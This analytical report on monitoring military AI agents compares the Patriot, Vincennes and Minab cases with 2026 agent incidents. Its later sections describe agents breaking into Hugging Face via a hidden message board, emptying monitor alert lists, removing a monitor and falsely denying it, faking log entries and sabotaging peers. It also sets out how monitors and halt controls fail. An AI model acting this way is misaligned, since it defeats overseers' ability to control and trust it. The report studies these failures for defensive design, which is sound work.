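The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. It based this classification on the aircraft's flight path and the lack of a reply from its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a radio query with a code. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based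 on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The computer had classified the Tornado as a threat partly because it received no IFF reply, so the missing reply gave the crew no independent reason to believe the classification. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a kind of power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A transponder without power might not have answered unencrypted queries either, but the board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

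Several people had checked the transponder without finding the fault. Ground crew tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any query during the mission. The aircrew could use the existing procedure for returning with a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure.

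The best independent evidence was the wider air picture at battalion headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably also have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but a crew that waits may be killed if the missile is real.

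The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which comes close to teaching automation bias. The training concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes that forces must check an automated system's critical safety functions and keep reviewing the rules for using it.

The two countries' inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules but emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and that officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's settings, rules, training or operation.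 If a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allied airmen, the people who wrote the rules and chose the criteria should explain their decisions. The British summary does not name those people.

On 2 April a Patriot system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile, and shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. This second shooting within two weeks suggests that the problem was not limited to one broken transponder.

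The British recommendations addressed the undetected fault. Every aircraft would exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit would show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. A monitoring layer likewise needs a regular test that requires a response, so that nobody assumes all is well when the monitor has actually failed.

### The Vincennes: accurate data and wrong reports

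The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 is a warning against concluding from the Patriot case that people should always question their machines more. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner as it climbed out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

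The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its data and many of the operators' actions on tape. Rear Admiral Fogarty compared the tapes with what the crew remembered in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). When the first missile left the ship, Aegis showed the airliner climbing through 12,950 feet at 385 knots and transmitting a civilian code. The ship later reported an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and transmitting a military code.

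The military code was probably a real signal from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the area his IFF equipment was querying stayed fixed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there may have answered, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators, but here the equipment's design helped mislead them. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the queried area follow the selected aircraft.

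The Vincennes also first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but its track number then changed to 4131. Four minutes later, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up between tracks in the data link, but the change illustrates a risk for any system in which agents can share or reuse identities.

The inquiry could not fully explain the reports of falling altitude. The officer responsible for tactical information began making them when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, and the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first one. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the officer to fit the data to the attack he expected. Three other people on watch supported him, but it is unclear whether they had reached the same conclusion independently. Their agreement may therefore have added little evidence,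 as can happen when two AI monitors share a model.

People who doubted the threat had less influence. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge the comment. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular airliner and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing them.

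The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, who relied on more junior operators, although the correct altitude was available on the adviser's own console. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information.

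Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry's report disagreed about how much a check would have helped. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the console would have exposed the error, and that the claim that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. He also doubted that the correct altitude would have shown whether the aircraft was a threat, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had not answered the ship's warnings. The investigators thought the airline pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the emergency frequency.

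Crist is more convincing on whether the adviser could have checked, since checking would have taken only a glance. Crowe's point about the decision is harder to dismiss, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Accurate data would have removed some of the reasons to fire but would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because such letters are meant to be private and this case was so public, and the secretary of defense agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, President Reagan accepted the findings. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting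 an airliner fly into a battle.

The proposed remedies included showing altitude on the large screens. Fogarty also suggested missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes, to test whether crews could hold their fire as well as hit a target. A headquarters could likewise include harmless but unusual behaviour among its planted test cases.

### What is known about the Minab strike

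On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, US lawmakers demanded the results of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October.

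*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the investigation of the strike cited outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. A Chinese account of the American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. US analysts had noticed in 2019 that the site's use had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

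If these accounts are right, some of the staff were reassured by the absence of a warning, though nobody had built the check that would have issued one. The claim that Maven recommended the school as a target comes from press reports. The retired general David Petraeus said that a person made the final decision, but that was his opinion. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

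### Evidence, time and the limits of the comparison

In all three older cases, people were present and had authority over the decision, but the evidence they could consult and how quickly they could consult it varied.

| Case | Best independent evidence | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, June 1980 | Direct sensor data at each command post | Minutes | Staff rejected the warning |
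| Tornado, 2003 | Air picture at a headquarters the crew could reach only by relay | About one minute | Crew fired |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Altitude on the operators' consoles | 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent | Captain fired |

Better access to evidence would have helped in both the Tornado and Vincennes cases. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the machine showed the correct altitude. The evidence on the Vincennes was available, but nobody with influence looked at it, so a headquarters should put crucial data where the person making the decision will see it.

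Three cases are too few to separate the effect of evidence and time from the other differences between them. The Patriot and Vincennes crews believed that a weapon was about to hit them, and their missile launches could not be undone. The NORAD staff were not in a gun battle, and they could reverse their first response because bomber crews can shut down their engines. This difference in reversibility supports the earlier argument for letting software contain a suspect agent quickly while leaving its destruction to a person.

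The comparison with AI agents is weakest on independent evidence. A missile launch produces heat that a satellite can detect and an object that a radar can track, but no second sensor checks the supply agent's memory. The agent's fault also produces no alarm, whereas the three older cases all centered on a false report of danger. The closest parallel is the Tornado's undetected transponder fault.

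Agents would also be harder to investigate. NORAD's engineers found the bad chip after they ran the system in the same configuration three days later and the error returned. The test also sent bomber crews to their aircraft a second time. An agent that has changed its memory since making a mistake may not repeat it when tested. The tapes from the Vincennes gave investigators a record independent of the crew's recollections, but much of the evidence about an AICA would come from the agent being investigated.

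None of these accidents involved deliberate deception. A chip that writes 2s at random soon produces reports of an attack that make no sense, but an intruder who controlled an agent would choose numbers that the staff expected to see.

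## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026: what monitoring caught and missed

In 2026 AI agents broke out of a test environment, silenced alerts meant for people and, in one case, falsely denied having removed a monitor. These incidents are more relevant to military agents than a faulty chip or a Patriot radar, because armed forces are starting to use the same kind of software. But they happened at civilian companies with fast networks and large security teams, and no enemy controlled the agents. Much of the information also comes from the company whose agents were at fault, so it can show how monitoring fails but not how often.

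### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same server, and some found a way to leave messages for each other there.

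*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found when OpenAI let it examine the records. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the hidden strings. They attacked mainly to learn about an automated scorer that they inferred would check how they had obtained the strings, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

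OpenAI normally has other models monitor an agent's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it reasons. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The company had left its usual safeguards off to find out what the models could do. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also describes the decision as intentional. The break-in is therefore evidence that agents can misbehave together, but not that an active monitor failed to catch them.

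| Date in 2026 | Event | People who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the package server | None reported |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | That team |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the server; security staff rebuild it, which erases the board | Security staff, who did not know what the board was |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | None reported |
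| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alert to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement, having notified Hugging Face | Everyone |

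The victim shut the agents out six days before OpenAI, their owner, received an alert. The alert came from ordinary security monitoring of OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were also attacking, so OpenAI might never have received it if the agents had attacked only outsiders.

One team had already seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about it. Their staff removed stolen credentials, closed a known route to administrator access and rebuilt the server. They treated the incident as a security fault in the server and did not realise that agents were using it to coordinate. Rebuilding the server also erased the messages, much as Blue-17 in NATO's scenario overwrites the agent it suspects. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and agents had a new board running within about a day.

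OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had used the findings of its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert would have helped only if its recipient had understood it, which did not happen in May.

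### Agents that did not report their peers

Some designs for military agents, including NATO's, expect agents to warn people about each other. At OpenAI, no agent warned a person about another agent. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board.

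Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. In OpenAI's account, one agent stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and resumed. A military agent could also mistake a peer's message for authorisation. A signature check would not prevent this, so the receiving agent would also need a fixed list of who may authorise what.

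In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also made its own log show a false result for a command. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. They found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries. Some agents also reasoned about faking the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure ran on them. A headquarters would also depend on activity logs and health checks, so it should collect both in a way that the agent can't tamper with.

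Even with good records, the investigation was hard. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent tried to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project, one analyst described the attempt without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A brigade investigating how it lost a battalion's fuel would have far less time and money, and might also have to rely on the suspect model to explain what went wrong.

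The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could redact the report. The transcripts support the date Hugging Face cut the agents off, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A planning agent with ordinary safeguards should therefore be much less likely to behave this way. But one cause, goals that agents cannot meet, could easily recur in a headquarters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A supply agent ordered to keep three days' fuel in stock when none is available is in a similar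 position, and needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot meet its goal.

### Routine instructions that silenced the monitor

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened monitoring that was switched on. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both. The agents were doing ordinary engineering work, so these cases are more relevant to housekeeping agents than the break-in is.

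The first incident happened on 3 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. The monitor that looked for misbehaviour then stalled. The agent at first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover safety alerts, and a subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. But the main agent later ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, and the subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was alerted. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

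Three days later, a user asked another agent to move software to a new setup by copying a reference version. A different agent had already told this agent never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required it to be absent, so restoring the monitor later would have made the test fail. The agent reported that the work was finished, and when the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

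Neither run was stopped automatically. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team. OpenAI published its report about two weeks later.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, but thinks it could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an instruction too far. The company plans to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular. The answer affects the remedy, because clearer instructions should help an agent that misreads them but would do little about a tendency to avoid monitors.

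Something like the Slack case could happen in a military unit. If a brigade went on radio silence, its staff might tell the housekeeping agent to stop all non-essential messages, and the agent might apply that order to the monitor's alerts. The monitor would continue to detect problems and log them, but the commander would be told, accurately, that the system had raised no alerts.

The safest protection is to deny housekeeping agents permission to change the monitor, its tests or its list of recipients. A rule stated in words can weaken each time one agent passes it to another, as happened with "never disable". A regular test alert that the duty officer must acknowledge, like the IFF check proposed after the Tornado accident, would also reveal an empty list of recipients.

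OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. A housekeeping agent that restarted the brigade's supply agent after a power cut could leave the supply agent unmonitored in the same way. Someone therefore needs an independent list of all running agents to compare with the list of agents the monitor covers.

### The Medicare portal

Reporting between organisations can take longer than detection. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*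 (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing in September that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

For part of the time between June and September, OpenAI's own staff may not have understood what had happened. But a monitor inside one organisation cannot help a victim in another until a person decides to tell the victim. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim within about a day of making the connection.

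A coalition would face the same problem if one army's agent entered an ally's supply system. The officer who received the alert might want to investigate first, then ask lawyers or a senior commander for permission to disclose it, while the ally continued to use corrupted data. A rule naming who must notify the ally, and by when, would remove some of that delay. The first notice could list only the records the ally should stop trusting.

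### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to a group. A group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, and agents that each accept correction may resist it as a group. Splitting a task among agents also defeated monitoring in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

The Hugging Face case supports the point about abilities, because agents used methods that other agents had discovered and probably got further than they would have alone. It is weaker evidence that safe agents can become unsafe together because, as Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

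An experiment by Anthropic shows that agents can cause trouble without conspiring. The company put several agents to work on the same codebase and gave them slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. None of the goals was harmful by itself, but the agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. A similar conflict could arise in a military headquarters if one agent were instructed to save fuel and another to keep every vehicle ready to move. If each began to cancel the other's bookings, a monitor might flag both as hijacked, although whoever set the goals would be at fault.

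Anderson also warns that failures can be strongly correlated. When one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow. He therefore recommends that monitors always use a different model from the agents they observe, ideally from a different family. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which correlation between two monitors removed most of the benefit of the second.

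A monitor bought from another supplier may be less independent of the agents it watches than a headquarters expects. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated without permission during hacking tests, by leaving messages in public code repositories. Two companies' models therefore behaved similarly, perhaps because both companies train agents to work in teams. A monitor from a different model family is still better than one from the same family, but only a test on planted faults can show how often the monitor and the agents fail together.

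Using a monitor's verdicts to train the agents creates a further difficulty. Anderson argues that if misbehaviour still brings rewards, training against a monitor puts pressure on the agents to hide the misbehaviour. An army that wants to train agents on its monitor's findings should keep a second monitor out of the training and use it only for checking.

### Which safeguards would survive jamming

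OpenAI published new safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that they cover three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

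The halt is the least suited to a jammed network, because the order has to reach the agent. It could still work inside a headquarters with an intact local network. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in July OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. In NATO's fictional scenario, an agent erases a peer about 28 seconds after the attack begins, so even an immediate order might arrive too late.

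One alternative is a permission that expires unless a person renews it. If the brigade lost contact with its supply agent for a day, the agent would stop ordering and the staff would order by hand. A cyber-defence agent should lose only its power to erase programs, because otherwise an enemy could switch off the defence by jamming the radios.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI requires responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default where people are available, because the agent does not carry on when an alert goes unanswered. On a vehicle cut off from its operators, nobody can answer, so every severe alert would lead to a pause, even if it was false. That may be acceptable for planning software but not for an agent fighting malware.

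An automatic stop that runs on the same local network as the agent works without an outside connection. OpenAI's version has a simple trigger, because a model in training should never reach the internet. Military agents have to communicate, so a commander would need a list of permitted connections and a system that automatically blocks all others. The list would also need to cover shared local services, because the agents at OpenAI first communicated through a server they were allowed to use.

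Monitoring an agent's chain of thought can also work locally with enough computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much is needed. At that rate, a server that could run five agents without monitoring could run only four with it. A headquarters might accept this, but a phone or drone may have no capacity to spare, and a monitor from a different model family would need its own memory. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. The brigade's supply agent poses another problem because it reasons honestly and sensibly from a false memory.

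Even on a good network, this kind of monitoring can act too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. Irreversible actions, such as erasing another agent, therefore need a check beforehand. OpenAI requires an automated reviewer for its internal coding agents, and after the October cases it updated the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. A similar reviewer on a headquarters server would keep working when outside links failed, as long as the agents could not change it.

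Measures that an army completes before deployment depend least on communications. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test whether its containment holds, and requires a review before a model moves to wider use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, though it acknowledges that these are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An army could require the same kind of argument for a group of agents and include a test with the radios off.

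Such tests will still miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures in a long-running model that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use. A unit beyond radio contact could not receive such a fix, so before leaving, its commander would need to know which agents to switch off if they behaved strangely and how to do the work without them.

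## Programme records, tests and audits: what militaries have fielded and who checks it

To test its agents before a unit loses radio contact, an army needs suitable methods and people to carry them out. The public records below, mostly from the United States, are press releases, officers' remarks, a review of testing methods and an audit of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work. They show what officials have promised and how many people check those promises, but none gives a measured miss rate for a monitoring agent in service.

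### In use, on trial or only announced

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a project called Agent Network. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on technology from Palantir and from Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI.

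The department said it had "launched" Agent Network, but it also promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and fielding. The announcement is therefore evidence that a project has started, but not that commanders already rely on it. The department didn't say in the announcement who or what would monitor the agents.

The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Agents that choose which findings to turn into options still narrow that decision before commanders make it. Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. The system identifies gaps in the picture and selects which sensors to query to fill them. If it overlooks a gap, it does not seek the missing information, and the officers may never learn that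 the gap exists.

More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, the Pentagon's older AI project, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Maven finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity. Maven therefore helps determine what analysts look at, but the number of users does not show how often it misses something.

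The GenAI.mil platform gives military staff access to commercial AI models. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Department of War has a separate project for agents rather than chatbots, called Enterprise Agents, to work out how to build and deploy them quickly and securely.

While that project continues, many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents and people can build their own, according to an intelligence security official interviewed for Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The official, who does not work on Agent Network, called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible. This is one anonymous person's view, but it strengthens the case for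 an independent list of running agents.

| System | Purpose | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Supports targeting analysis and command decisions | In use by more than 100,000 people |
| GenAI.mil | Gives staff access to commercial AI models | In use |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Analyse and defend Army networks | Trained in isolation, then allowed onto the live network |
| AICA, from NATO's research group | Fights malware on military devices | Prototype, tried in a 2022 exercise |
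| Agent Network | Turns intelligence into options for commanders | Announced in June 2026, with testing promised |
| Project Griffin | Provides more agents to defend Army networks | Two companies selected by October 2026 |

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen civilians and service members under a colonel, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The team first built agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts.

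The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot harm the live network. People oversee and retrain them, then gradually let them work on the Army's part of the military network. There, a human operator checks an agent's work and retrains it before the two move on to the next task.

Lieutenant General Eubank said in October that none of the agents had "strayed to this point", and credited tight limits on what they may do. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs people checked and what share of errors they would have noticed. Suppose they checked 300 runs and found no straying. The command could then be 95% confident that agents stray in fewer than 1% of runs if the checkers would notice every case, or in fewer than 2% if they would notice only half.

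Retraining further weakens the evidence, because the agent that starts the next task differs somewhat from the one that completed the last. Eubank plans to relax the guardrails step by step as the agents learn. Unless the team repeats its tests after retraining, each relaxation would depend partly on the record of an earlier version.

Checking each task is a strong safeguard while there are few agents, but will be harder to sustain as their number grows. The Army received more than 100 industry submissions for Project Griffin and narrowed the field to ten companies, then two. A different team, Task Force Secure, will run those agents, so someone will need to combine the two teams' records to catch patterns that span both.

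### Eight things that testers take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined whether established testing methods suit agents like these. They screened 26 documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test.

Richard and colleagues start from the assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For the brigade's monitoring agent, the claim might be that it catches 95% of hijacked agents, and the evidence might be that it caught 95 of 100 in a trial. The argument would need to include reasons to think the trial resembles work in the brigade. Richard and colleagues conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument. A supplier can complete every required test and still have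 little basis for predicting how the system will behave in service.

They identify eight assumptions in four clusters. Specifiability means testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to design tests. Stability means the description stays true. Composability means tests of the parts are a good guide to how the whole system behaves, and supervisability means a person can control the system. The last column of the table applies the assumptions to a monitoring agent.

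| Cluster | Assumption | How a monitoring agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can group similar behaviour and test a sample | Two alerts look alike, but only one leads to a dangerous response |
| Specifiability | Testers know the kinds of input in advance | The monitor chooses which records to read |
| Specifiability | The connected systems and tools stay the same | Staff add new agents for it to watch |
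| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Earlier alerts in its memory affect later verdicts |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its baseline moves every day |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It begins to favour fewer alerts over better detection |
| Composability | Components behave as they did in separate tests | It misreads another agent's summary |
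| Supervisability | A person has the understanding, authority and time to intervene | The alert arrives after the action |

In one of several vignettes by Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes two transfers of units. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second moves the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the attackers exposed. A tester who classified both as "unit reassignments" and tested only one could approve the system without seeing the dangerous case.

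In another vignette, three agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Staff officers might once have found the conflict by talking to each other, but an agent now coordinates the work, so those conversations no longer happen. Testing each planner separately would not reveal the problem.

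Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models that each seemed safe. Attacked separately, the models complied less than 3% of the time, but the combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is still a strong reason to test a supply agent, its monitor and its housekeeper together, because an intruder will not limit an attack to one of them at a time.

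The general argument is persuasive, but Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from documents and did not test agents in a headquarters. Classified programmes may already have solved some of them, and testers adapt their methods in ways that official documents do not record. The review focuses on Western practice, so it is not evidence about how China tests its agents.

### Unchanged software, changed behaviour

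The vignette "Nothing to declare" is the closest to the brigade's case. In it, the agent carries its own inferences from one watch to the next, and its growing memory changes its behaviour without triggering a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was when it passed its test, but would also remove the continuity that makes it useful.

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as certified. Testers periodically give the copy some of the same inputs as the working system and compare the results. A frozen copy of the brigade's supply agent would not contain the false fact about transferred vehicles. Given the same stock reports, it might order 40,000 litres of fuel while the working agent ordered 34,000. The monitor treats 34,000 as normal, but the difference between the two orders would give someone a reason to investigate.

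The frozen copy would also lack genuine changes since its certification, such as a transfer of vehicles, so a difference is only a reason to investigate. If the testers also replayed the forged message, the copy might accept the same false information.

Testers could then change one item in the working agent's memory at a time while keeping everything else the same. If removing the memory of the vehicle transfer brought the order back to 40,000 litres, they would know that this memory had caused the change. They would still need to find out whether the memory was true, which is easier if the agent recorded where each memory came from. Richard and colleagues note that few deployed systems seem to keep such records.

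Testers also need to repeat their runs. If a monitoring agent catches between 14 and 18 of the same 20 recorded faults across ten runs, a single run in which an updated version catches 17 doesn't show whether it has improved. This problem is common in research on groups of agents. According to a study that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating such groups were smaller than the variation between runs.

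A monitor that uses a language model to judge other agents needs tests of its own. In the first benchmark with expert-labelled examples, no such judge did well on every type of task. Other researchers found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning could change its verdict. Changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised one kind of error by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that these judges are better for exploring and sorting cases than for certifying a system. A headquarters could reasonably use one to decide which logs an officer reads first, but shouldn't treat its approval as proof that an agent is safe.

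### Narrow claims, expiry dates and named owners

Because broad claims about agents are hard to support, Richard and colleagues propose narrower ones. One such claim would be that the monitor flags any daily fuel order more than 30% above or below average, for one kind of supply agent in a brigade. This can be tested, whereas "the monitor keeps the supply agents safe" is too vague. A commander who read the narrower claim would know that it doesn't cover the corrupted agent's orders, which are 15% low. The gap in monitoring would remain, but the commander would no longer take "no alerts" to rule out a fuel shortage.

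Some claims can become rules that software enforces. For example, a separate program could block the monitoring agent from isolating a supply agent during an operation unless an officer approves. Testing this block is easier than testing whether the monitor always shows good judgement. The block does not help if the officer approves without checking or the monitor fails to raise an alert.

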